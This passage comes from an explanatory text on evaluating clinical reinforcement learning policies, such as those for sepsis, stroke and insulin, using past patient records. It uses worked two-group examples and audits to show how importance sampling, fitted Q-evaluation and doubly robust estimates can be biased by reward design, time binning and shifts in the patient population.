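V = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ × (wᵢ₀ × wᵢ₁ × … × wᵢₜ) × rᵢₜ

Here wᵢₜ is the weight for the single decision at step *t*. A weighted version replaces *n* at each step with the sum of the products at that step. This helps a policy such as GLUCOSE, whose reward depends on glucose readings throughout the day. It doesn't help a sepsis policy whose only reward is survival, because that reward comes at the last step and must be multiplied by the whole product.

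### How many patients are left?

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, since a few patients decide the result. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted records:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For "always treat early", the effective sample size is 10,000² / (1,400 × 25 + 1,500 × 4), or about 2,439, which is about 24% of the 10,000 records.

Suppose each patient faces five such decisions, with the risk group drawn afresh each time. The remaining fraction is 0.244⁵, or about 0.09%, so 10,000 records are worth about nine. Only about 20 patients would have received early treatment at all five decisions. One of them who was low-risk every time would have a weight of 3,125 and could supply roughly a quarter of the total weight, but only about 40% of samples this size would include such a patient.

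Treating sepsis often involves more than five decisions. Pei and colleagues found an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 even for a model trained to imitate clinicians, because small differences in probability multiply over a stay. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 and cites 10% of the records as a common minimum. Shorter time steps also reduce the effective sample size, because they give a policy more chances to differ from the clinicians. On Sun and Tang's validation patients, it reached about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

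Analysts have several ways to keep more of the data. Sun and Tang evaluated a softened policy, which puts 90% of its probability on the recommended action and spreads the other 10% according to the clinicians' habits. Pei and colleagues kept each step's weight between one twentieth and 20, which reduces the variance but can bias the estimate. At their Beijing hospital, they instead blended the candidate with the clinicians' policy. They used the largest share of the candidate that kept the effective sample size to at least 10% of the validation patients, and never below ten, while no single patient held more than 10% of the total weight. Softening and blending both estimate the value of the altered policy, but the hospital may be planning to install the original.

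Marginalised importance weighting avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies would reach each combination of state and action, rather than how likely each would be to produce a whole course of treatment. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that recalibrating these weights cut the average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a standard set of offline learning tasks. None of its reported tests used patient data.

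### Predicting future reward

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use importance weights at all. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a series of ordinary regressions:

1. Start with any guess, Q₀(s, a), at the total future reward after action *a* in state *s*.
2. For every recorded step, compute a target y = r + γ × Q₀(s′, π(s′)). Here s′ is the next state in the record, and π(s′) is the action the candidate would take there.
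3. Fit a model that predicts *y* from *s* and *a*. Call it Q₁.
4. Put Q₁ in place of Q₀ and repeat, for a set number of rounds.
5. Average the final Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states.

Fitted Q-evaluation values the candidate policy rather than the best one, because step 2 uses the action the candidate would choose. The method for learning a policy uses almost the same equation but takes the maximum over all actions in that step.

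With a single decision, the regression only has to estimate survival under early treatment, which is 90% in the low-risk group and 65% in the high-risk group. Averaging over the 7,000 low-risk and 3,000 high-risk patients gives 82.5%. This estimate is usually steadier than one from importance sampling because no single patient can dominate it, but a poor model can bias it. A regression that ignored risk would predict 77.1% survival for everyone treated early, with a narrow interval. Jiang and Li note that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

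The **doubly robust** estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. For one decision, it averages this quantity over patients:

V̂(s) + w × (r − R̂(s, a))

R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the treatment the patient received, and V̂(s) is the predicted reward under the candidate. For a longer course, the calculation runs backwards from the last step, with a value of zero after the end:

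Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The name reflects that the estimate is still correct when one part is wrong, as long as the other is right. With the correct weights of 5 and 2, the regression that ignores risk gives a prediction of 77.1%, the weighted errors add 5.4 points, and the estimate is 82.5%. With the correct regression and wrong weights, such as 3.45 for every patient treated early (1 divided by the overall 29%), the prediction errors average zero in each group, so the weighted errors add nothing and the estimate is again 82.5%. If both parts ignore risk, the estimate is 77.1%.

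Long courses of treatment still produce high variance, because the correction multiplies weights as importance sampling does. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) developed a weighted doubly robust version to reduce this variance. They also proposed MAGIC, which *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as a weighted average of different blends of the model and the doubly robust estimate.

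| Method | What it must get right |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The clinicians' probability of every recorded action |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same, with enough records for its bias to fade |
| Per-decision importance sampling | The clinicians' probabilities up to each reward |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The future reward of the actions the candidate would take |
| Doubly robust | Either the clinicians' probabilities or the future reward |

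Jiang and Li note that testing a candidate policy on the same patient data used to learn it can bias both the doubly robust and importance sampling estimates.

### Assumptions behind every method

**Overlap** means that whenever the candidate would give a treatment, clinicians sometimes gave it to similar patients. In symbols, μ(a | s) must be above zero wherever π(a | s) is. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses importance weights to check this, since a weight is undefined when the clinicians' probability is zero. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data need to cover only the states and actions that the candidate would lead to.

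A treatment that clinicians gave once in a thousand cases produces a weight of 1,000, so overlap alone is not enough in practice. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) therefore assumes an upper limit on the weight at each step, which would be 5 in the two-group example. It also assumes that this limit falls towards 1 over the course of treatment, so that differences from the clinicians' choices don't compound. A sepsis policy that differs from those choices as much on day three as on day one would not meet that condition.

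**No unmeasured confounding** means that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the hospital never recorded risk. An analyst would see that clinicians treated 29% of patients early, weight each of those patients by 3.45 and estimate survival at 77.1%. The effective sample size would be 2,900, higher than with the correct weights, so a high effective sample size does not show that an estimate is unbiased. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so the assumption has to rest on clinical knowledge.

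**An unchanged environment** means that the mix of patients, their responses to treatment and the way their conditions are recorded all stay the same. The 82.5% figure applies to a population that is 70% low-risk. Analysts can correct for some changes in the population, but only with information about the new patients.

These methods also need recorded outcomes. Wei and colleagues give the example of quality-of-life questionnaires in chronic disease, which patients may skip because their symptoms have worsened. Leaving those patients out makes treatment look better than it was. They use the patient's next recorded state to fill in the missing reward, assuming that this state carries information about the reward and doesn't itself affect whether the reward was recorded.

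### Estimating the clinicians' probabilities

In a randomised trial, researchers know the probability of each treatment because they set it. With ordinary records, they have to estimate it with a model of the clinicians' choices. That model has to be calibrated, meaning that among patients for whom it predicts a 20% chance of early treatment, about 20% should have received it. Predicting the most likely treatment correctly is not enough, because importance sampling divides by the probability itself.

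Small errors in an estimated treatment probability matter most when the probability is low. If a model estimated that low-risk patients had a 15% chance of early treatment instead of 20%, the weight of each one treated early would rise from 5 to 6.67. The plain estimate would then be 103.5% survival, which is impossible. The weighted version would give 83.9%, which is harder to recognise as wrong. If the same error occurred at five decisions in a row, the patient's weight would be 4.2 times too large.

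Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50% in a simple simulation where an agent moves around a map for 15 steps. They then compared four models of clinicians' choices in sepsis: logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, the last of which Sun and Tang later used.

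For the sickest patients, the neural network's probabilities differed from the reference by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the nearest-neighbour model's by 0.20. That comparison is biased towards the nearest-neighbour model, because the reference was also an average over similar patients. In a more convincing test, Raghu and colleagues split the patients in two, treated the clinicians' behaviour in one half as the candidate policy, and estimated its value from the other half. They then compared the estimate with the actual outcomes of the first half. With a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 for the neural network. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice of model made almost no difference, because the prediction of future reward dominated the result.

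There is still no agreed way to choose a model that estimates patients' chances of receiving each treatment, as Sun and Tang acknowledge. They tuned theirs by how well it ranked patients by those chances, but a model can rank patients perfectly even if its probabilities are all too low.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same records used for the evaluation often gives a smaller error than using the true probabilities. In the earlier sample with 1,500 low-risk patients treated early, the true probability of 20% gave an estimate of 87.0%. The observed frequency, 1,500 out of 7,000, gives a weight of 4.67 and an estimate of exactly 82.5%, because it corrects for clinicians having treated more patients early than usual by chance.

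### Intervals for treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Suppose clinicians had never treated a low-risk patient early. The records would contain no evidence about how early treatment affects these patients, who make up 70% of the total. Under "always treat early", overall survival would be 19.5% if all of them died and 89.5% if all of them survived. Waiting with everyone has a known survival rate of 80.9%, which lies inside this range, so the data cannot rank the two policies. Any method that returns a single number for "always treat early" must rely on an assumption about how low-risk patients would respond.

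*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how much such assumptions matter in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated patient population built from MIMIC-III records to compare policies. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 actions. An action counts as supported in a state if clinicians took it there more than 20 times, and only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action combinations qualify. For the rest, the simulator normally assumes that the action works like the average of the supported actions in that state. Under a harsher optional rule, any unsupported action leads to death. When a policy picks treatments at random, simulated patients have a 78% chance of survival under the averaging rule and about 1% under the death rule.

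Alif and colleagues show that the two rules can give lower and upper limits on a policy's value. The death rule gives a lower limit whatever the true effects are, because nothing is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if unsupported actions are no better than the supported actions whose average replaces them. Without that assumption, the upper limit is the lower limit plus the share of treatment courses that include an unsupported action, as if all of those patients survived.

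| Policy | Courses with an unsupported action | Lower limit | Upper limit, no hidden benefit | Upper limit, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported actions only | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, supported actions only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, all actions | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
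| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy certainly ranks above another when its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. The best supported policy beats unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning without any assumption (0.875 against 0.838). It beats the clinicians only if their rare treatments had no hidden benefit, since 0.875 is above the clinicians' lower limit of 0.782 but below their upper limit of 0.892. When the intervals overlap, it is more honest to report both intervals than to rank the policies.

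Overlap is usual. Among pairs of policies in which at least one used unsupported actions, the data settled 6.6% of comparisons without any assumption and 46.3% assuming no hidden benefit. Half of the comparisons that needed the assumption would fail if the hidden benefit were only 9% of its largest possible size. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting the size at which a comparison fails, and publishing which actions have support and how often clinicians took them.

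The method's intervals account only for uncertainty about the missing treatments. In a separate sepsis simulator where the truth was known, the method certified 152,237 comparisons using the exact effects of supported actions, and none was wrong. When it had to estimate those effects from simulated records, 10.6% of the certified comparisons were wrong, rising to 43.7% when the patient states also left out diabetes. A hospital would need to add ordinary statistical uncertainty to these intervals, and it would still face confounding.

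### What released data must preserve

Analysts often evaluate a policy using a reduced copy of the patient records, with fields removed or values grouped to protect privacy or save space. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the condition under which evaluation remains possible for a single decision: all patients who look identical in the released data must have the same importance weight for each action. Otherwise, different populations can produce the same released data yet give the policy different values.

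The two-group example fails this test if the hospital releases treatments and outcomes without the risk group. Patients treated early then look alike in the data, but some should have a weight of 5 and others 2. Even an analyst who knew the size of each group and the clinicians' probabilities could not tell which of the 2,235 survivors were low-risk. Survival under "always treat early" could therefore be anywhere from 66.8% to 86.7%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

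The condition also allows a release to merge any patients whose weights match, so the full medical history is often unnecessary. In some cases, the difference in value between two policies can still be calculated exactly even though neither policy's own value can, because the ambiguous parts cancel.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok illustrate this with HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts to walk, which recorded steps minute by minute. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When they grouped the counts into five-minute blocks, they could no longer tell which side of the threshold a person was on at 6.4% to 6.9% of the 6,590 time points. With 30-minute blocks, they typically couldn't tell at about half of the time points. Keeping the 40-minute total as well let them tell in every case.

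Because the weights depend on the candidate policy, a data release that is adequate for one version can be inadequate for the next. Suppose a sepsis policy used only the latest blood pressure, and a revision also considered how fast the pressure had fallen over the past hour. A dataset with one blood pressure reading per four-hour step might be enough to value the original policy, but patients who should get different weights under the revision would have identical records. The hospital would have to go back to the original readings, if it had kept them.

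## Why can the estimate be wrong before anything changes?

A policy can appear to beat clinicians on records from its own hospitals and years even when it is no better than they are. Audits of stroke, insulin and sepsis policies have found results that depended on how analysts defined the reward, divided time into steps or interpreted a clinician's decision to stop treatment.

### A gain that depended on the reward

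In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee audited a policy for choosing drugs after a stroke caused by a clot, using records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large South Korean hospitals since April 2018. The policy chose among six options soon after admission and again at discharge. Most options were antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant, which prevent clots in different ways, with or without a statin.

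The main part of the reward was disability after three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One grade of disability changes the reward by about 0.167. The policy scored slightly higher than the clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee then added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, which seems sensible, and the gain grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee also subtracted from each part of the reward what the patient's condition at admission predicted, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

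| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Disability, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Disability minus its predicted value | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability minus its predicted value, with the original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and penalty, each minus its predicted value | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

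The patients and the learning algorithm were the same in every row. Depending on the reward, the learned policy looked significantly better than the clinicians, significantly worse, or about the same.

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Patients with severe strokes get different treatment from patients with mild ones and end up more disabled whatever treatment they get. Data from admission predicted 70% of the variation in disability three months later, so the reward mostly measures how ill the patient was at the start. If the value model doesn't fully separate severity from treatment, it overrates treatments that usually go to patients with a good prognosis.

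In the two-group sepsis example, suppose a model that ignores risk is used to evaluate the policy "always wait". Of the patients whose clinicians waited, 84.2% survived, compared with 82.1% of all patients, so the model estimates that the policy would raise survival by 2.1 percentage points. In fact, only 80.9% would survive if everyone waited, a loss of 1.2 points. If we first subtract the average survival in each patient's risk group (91.6% or 60%) from that patient's outcome, the same model estimates a loss of 0.7 points, which has the right sign but is too small.

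With a perfect value model, this subtraction would not change the difference between the two policies' values, because a patient's prognosis at admission is the same whichever policy follows. Rhee attributes the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 to error in the value model, which fits the example above. But Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, and the rewards with prognosis removed left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. The published results don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

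Other analyses in the audit support the main conclusion. When the outcome was disability after one year, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004 once Rhee removed prognosis. Removing prognosis also eliminated 75% of the apparent benefit in a simpler comparison of patients with and without statins, which used no reinforcement learning. None of the treatments Rhee compared significantly reduced repeat strokes, which these drugs are mainly meant to prevent.

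The E-value, a common test for confounding, would have missed the problem. As Murray and colleagues explain, it measures how sensitive an association is to a confounder left out of the analysis. It was 1.46 for the OVISS vasopressin rule and 18.37 for the stroke policy's gain of 0.0101. The higher value suggests that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain that gain. But severity was in the records, and it affected the estimate through the reward, which the E-value doesn't measure.

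The E-value of 18.37 is also less impressive than it looks. Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, so it depends on precision as well as effect size. It rises to 302 if all 15 training runs are counted as independent. It is not comparable with the figure for OVISS.

### Overestimates from the policy's own values

A learning algorithm produces Q-values during training, so the quickest way to estimate a policy's value is to average the Q-values of the actions it recommends. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that this direct estimate was 5 to 131 times as large as the one from fitted Q-evaluation. Part of the reason is that the learning algorithm, unlike fitted Q-evaluation, picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. An action can have the highest Q-value because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so always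 picking the highest biases the estimate upward.

Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee calls this speculative, and there are good reasons to discount it. The calculation uses the top of the 5-to-131 range, and Rhee reports that the studies with gains of 0.10 to 0.32 used weighted importance sampling or matching, not direct Q-values.

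Importance sampling was no help in evaluating the stroke policy. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records, even with just two decisions per patient. Clinicians gave an anticoagulant without a statin to 2.5% of patients, but the policy recommended this much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. For two decisions to produce a weight that large, the model of clinicians' behaviour must have assigned their actual choices a probability of around one in 30 million each, which is too small to estimate from 45,000 patients.

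### A six-step checklist and its limits

From this experience Rhee drew up a checklist for studies that report a gain over clinicians.

| Step | Check | Result for the stroke policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on direct Q-values if they are at least twice as high | Direct values were 5 to 131 times as high |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records | 0.21% |
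| 3 | Calculate an E-value, but don't treat a high one as sufficient | 18.37 with the early-deterioration penalty |
| 4 | Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and estimate again | Gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 |
| 5 | Repeat the analysis with other causal methods | Statin benefit fell by 75%, with no significant fall in repeat strokes |
| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups persist | Differences by severity persisted, but a pattern across hospitals vanished |

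Rhee applied the list to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician and Alberta coronary policy studies. None of the three reported fitted Q-evaluation or removed prognosis from the reward. The list comes from one registry, and nobody has tested it on another. The 10% threshold is also hard to meet. When Sun and Tang tested a four-hour sepsis policy on roughly 2,750 patients, the effective sample size was about 162, or about 6%.

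Step 4 also risks over-adjustment. Clinicians choose treatments partly from what they know at admission, so a model that predicts outcomes from the same information attributes some of the treatment's real effect to that information. Rhee estimated that this removes at most 27% of the effect. When Rhee added known effects to simulated outcomes, the loss was 24% to 26%. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still under 3% of one grade of disability. However, the 27% limit assumes that treatment has the same effect on everyone, and a personalised policy is useful mainly when effects differ.

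The stroke registry is also an unusual place to test a sequential policy. Because 98.3% of patient features were practically identical at both decisions, there was almost no sequence to learn from. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve. The p-values come from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of the same patients, so every result, including the original gain, is probably less certain than they suggest. Rhee is the sole author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. The audit is strong evidence that this policy's gain was too small to matter, but weaker evidence that other published gains are false.

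### Errors of timing

Like the choice of reward, binning patient records (resampling them into fixed time intervals) can distort the estimate. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed used binning. Real care doesn't follow a fixed schedule, so binning can change which event appears to have come first.

Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:50 and raises the insulin dose at 11:05, and an analyst divides the day into four-hour windows, one starting at 10:00. If the state and the action both come from that window, the state includes glucose readings from after 11:05, which the extra insulin may already have lowered. The policy then learns from information the nurse didn't have, which is called *look-ahead bias*. Analysts usually avoid this, as Sun and Tang do, by taking the state from the previous window. But the high reading at 10:50 then belongs to the next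 state, so in the processed record the nurse appears to raise insulin for no reason, and glucose appears to rise afterwards.

Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time windows reverses the order of a glucose reading and the dose change that followed it. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they looked for high readings followed by a dose increase, and low readings followed by a decrease or stop. More than 70% of these pairs fell into a single window, so binning reversed their order. Wider windows reversed more pairs because the dose changes came soon after the readings. The median time from a high reading to a dose increase was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window about 77% of the time and a four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging the readings in a window also hid dangerous values. For example,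 glucose readings of 3 and 12 mmol/L average to 7.5, which is normal.

To test whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts in place of some animal studies. They changed it so that each insulin decision lasted a random time, from 10 minutes to two hours, and generated training data by treating virtual patients with a moderately good policy. They trained three algorithms on the original data, on data cut into 10-minute decisions, and on data grouped into two-hour and four-hour bins, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

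The two algorithms that try to improve on past treatment succeeded when trained on the original timings. When trained on four-hour bins, every algorithm did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on the binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The likely reason is that the algorithms had found actions that looked good only because of the binning, and the evaluation used records with the same fault.

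By contrast, when the data were cut into 10-minute decisions, evaluation stayed fairly accurate, but most of the policies were still worse than the one that had produced the data. A two-hour infusion had become twelve separate decisions, so policies were trained as if treatment could be corrected every 10 minutes, when it couldn't. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real intervals and discounting by elapsed time, as the semi-Markov method behind the warfarin policy does.

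Their simulator probably exaggerates some of the damage. It set decision times at random, while real nurses tend to act sooner when a patient is in trouble. Its patients also had far fewer measurements than intensive care patients, so the 1.5-to-3 range should not be used to correct published sepsis results. The reversed order, however, comes from real records.

Binning also creates a problem that better estimation can't fix. The clinicians who produced the data were reacting to individual readings, so four-hour averages may not be enough to evaluate even a policy that uses only those averages. Patients with the same average may need different weights, which violates the condition that Lee and colleagues set for data releases.

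### Does a shorter time step help?

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays with sepsis. To compare policies fairly, they tested each on data with every step size. These results are for policies trained with four-hour steps, using their more stable training method. Scores run from 0 to 100, with survival counted as 100, and the clinicians scored 94.1.

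| Time step of the test data | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97.6 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 92.7 | 96.7 |

Importance sampling scores the four-hour policy above the clinicians on one-hour and four-hour data and below them on two-hour and eight-hour data. Fitted Q-evaluation gives its lowest score where importance sampling gives its highest. Some of the variation arises because Sun and Tang selected a policy separately for each row. All four importance sampling intervals include the clinicians' score, so none of these results shows a difference from ordinary care.

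Sun and Tang conclude that time steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. That held only when they estimated the clinicians' behaviour once, with a nearest-neighbour model, and used that estimate throughout; the pattern changed when a neural network learned the behaviour during training. They also set the minimum effective sample sizes by hand. Their study is good evidence that step size affects the results, but it doesn't establish which step size is right.

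The best time step also depends on the treatment. Zhang and colleagues used 24-hour steps for steroids, partly because daily data are more complete, but they acknowledge that steps this long may miss rapid deterioration or a sudden need for more vasopressor.

### When clinicians stop treatment

Vasopressor doses usually fall because a patient is recovering, but they also fall when a patient is dying and the family and doctors agree to stop life support and focus on comfort. In the second case, lactate may be rising as the dose comes down. If the records don't include the reason for the lower dose, an algorithm may learn that high lactate calls for less treatment, which is the opposite of what guidelines recommend.

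*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested two sepsis models, MedDT and HCT-RL, for this error. MedDT predicts the clinicians' next dose from the patient's measurements, past doses and outcome. HCT-RL doesn't use past doses as inputs and gives less weight to common actions. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its error in predicting clinicians' doses was much smaller (0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value by fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

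Ren and Liao then replaced the lactate values in real patient records with a series of fixed levels, from low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. As lactate rose, HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10%, while MedDT reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed the reduction at the most extreme levels. In another test, they lowered blood pressure, either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate. On newer records from the same Boston hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor to patients with all three signs of shock than to those with low blood pressure alone.

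The test shows that a model can score well and still respond to a warning sign in the wrong direction, but it gives weaker evidence about the cause. The records had no labels for end-of-life care, so Ren and Liao inferred that it explained the response. The lactate test also combined fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it doesn't show which of them MedDT reduced. Because past doses were left unchanged, MedDT received combinations of high lactate and low doses that may rarely occur in real patients, and that alone could have caused the odd response.

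MedDT imitates clinicians, so it may copy the withdrawal of treatment in end-of-life care. An algorithm that learns from survival could make the opposite error and overvalue continued treatment, because these patients usually died after their vasopressor was stopped and the algorithm might treat stopping it as the cause of death. A hospital that records when the goal of care changes could at least identify these patients and check how much they affect the result.

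### Comparing an old version with a new one

These choices can change which policy looks best. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the public sepsis records used to train the AI Clinician. The algorithms' performance varied widely with the evaluation method and the reward, and in some cases a policy that chose treatments at random beat the learned ones. They first had to remove one patient measurement from the state because it recorded the fluid given in the current four hours, which was part of the action the policy was supposed to choose.

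The same thing can happen when a hospital revises a policy. Suppose the current version scores 94.0. The developers retrain it, but they also shorten the time step and add a penalty to the reward. The new version scores 95.5. As with Festor and colleagues' revised reward, a fair comparison requires scoring the old version in the new way too. If it gets 95.4, the new policy accounts for only 0.1 of the 1.5 points. Scoring a random policy in the same way is another easy check. If the random policy also scores higher than the clinicians, the evaluation is not measuring the quality of treatment.

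An old policy has to be adapted before it can be tested on data with a different time step. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, Sun and Tang repeated each recommendation for four hours, as a hospital would. Their four-hour data had only one patient state per window, so to test a one-hour policy on it, they repeated the policy's first recommendation for the whole window. This prevents the policy from responding to changes within the window, which is the main reason to prefer a shorter step.

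The same test can favour one version of a policy over another. In Frost and colleagues' simulator, evaluation on time-binned data overestimated the performance of policies trained on binned data. A hospital replacing a binned version with one that uses real timings could therefore find that the better policy scores lower. It is safer to compare the two on records that keep the original times, and to score them on an outcome, such as survival, that the developers did not redefine for the new version.

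## What happens when patients or clinical practice change?

A hospital's records describe the patients it had and the treatments it used at the time. Either can change, and each change distorts a policy's estimated value in its own way. The difference becomes clear if we write the probability of a patient's whole course as a product:

P(course) = P(s₀) × Πₜ [ μ(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

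The first term is the chance that a patient arrives in state s₀. Π means that we multiply the bracketed terms across all steps. The bracket contains the probabilities of the clinicians' choice, the patient's response to the treatment, and the outcome that the reward scores. The two-group sepsis example has only one step, so response and outcome merge into a single survival rate. The chance that a patient is high-risk, gets an early vasopressor and survives is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.65, or 9.75%, which matches the 975 such patients among 10,000.

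To value a candidate policy, the analyst computes the same product for future patients, with the candidate's π in place of the clinicians' μ. The new product divided by the old one is the weight each past patient should carry. If only the treatment rule differs, every other term cancels and leaves π/μ, so importance sampling needs no model of how the body responds to treatment. If another term has also changed, it doesn't cancel, and the analyst has to supply the ratio of its new value to its old one.

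| Example of a change | Term it alters | Candidate's value | Clinicians' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More low-risk patients arrive | P(s₀) | Changes | Changes |
| Clinicians treat more high-risk patients early | μ(a \| s) | Stays the same | Changes |
| A more resistant infection spreads | P(s′ \| s, a) | Changes | Changes |
| Better care after discharge raises 90-day survival | P(r \| s, a) | Changes | Changes |

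A change in recording alone alters none of these events, only how the records describe them.

What the policy controls determines which term a change belongs to. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics sooner, its doctors would call that a change in practice. For a policy that chooses only fluid and vasopressor doses, it is a change in how patients respond to those doses, which is much harder to correct.

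### A different mix of patients

Suppose the share of low-risk patients rises from 70% to 90%, while treatment works as before in each group and clinicians keep their habits.

| Survival under | 70% low-risk | 90% low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 82.12% | 88.44% |
| Always treat early | 82.50% | 87.50% |
| Treat only high-risk patients early | 83.90% | 89.30% |

"Always treat early" goes from 0.38 points better than the clinicians to 0.94 points worse. It does 1.6 points worse than they do among low-risk patients and 5 points better among high-risk ones, so it falls behind once low-risk patients make up more than about 76% of the population. The policy that uses severity stays ahead of the clinicians at any mix because it picks the better treatment in each group, although its lead shrinks from 1.78 points to 0.86.

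A hospital that had adopted an "always treat early" policy would see its survival rate rise by five points. Staff could not tell from that increase that the policy had become worse than the clinical practice it replaced.

Analysts can correct for the new mix with a second weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) uses the density ratio q(s)/p(s), where q(s) and p(s) describe how common patient state s is among new and past patients. With two groups, the ratio is each group's new share divided by its past share: 90/70, or 1.29, for low-risk patients and 10/30, or 0.33, for high-risk patients. Multiplying these by the treatment weights of 5 and 2 gives 6.43 and 0.67. The 1,260 low-risk survivors of early treatment then count as 8,100, and the 975 high-risk survivors count as 650. The total is 8,750 out of 10,000,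 which gives the correct survival rate of 87.5%.

Real patients differ on dozens of measurements, too many to calculate the ratio from a table of shares. Kato and colleagues instead estimate it directly from two sets of patient states, one old and one new, without needing the new patients' treatments or outcomes. This matters most for diseases that progress slowly, because a hospital could re-estimate a coronary policy for this year's patients without waiting five years for their outcomes.

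Their main estimator adds the ratio to the doubly robust formula:

V = (average of V̂(s) over new patients) + (average of [q(s)/p(s)] × w × (r − R̂(s, a)) over past patients)

With the bad regression that ignores risk, the first part gives 77.1% and the second adds 10.4 points, for a total of 87.5%. Without the density ratio, the estimate would stay at 82.5%, five points too low for the new population. Kato and colleagues point out that when the population shifts, the ordinary doubly robust estimator loses its double protection and is reliable only if the outcome model is right. Even data from a randomised trial need the density ratio, because knowing how the trial assigned treatment doesn't show how the new patients differ.

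The correction reduces precision. In the example, the effective sample size for "always treat early" falls from about 2,439 to 1,709. The correction also needs past records from every type of patient who will now arrive, so adult records can't be reweighted to represent adolescents. When a course of treatment involves many decisions, one ratio for the starting state is enough, provided that patients still respond to treatment as they did before. If developers don't know what the new patient mix will be, they can instead learn a policy for the worst mix they consider plausible.

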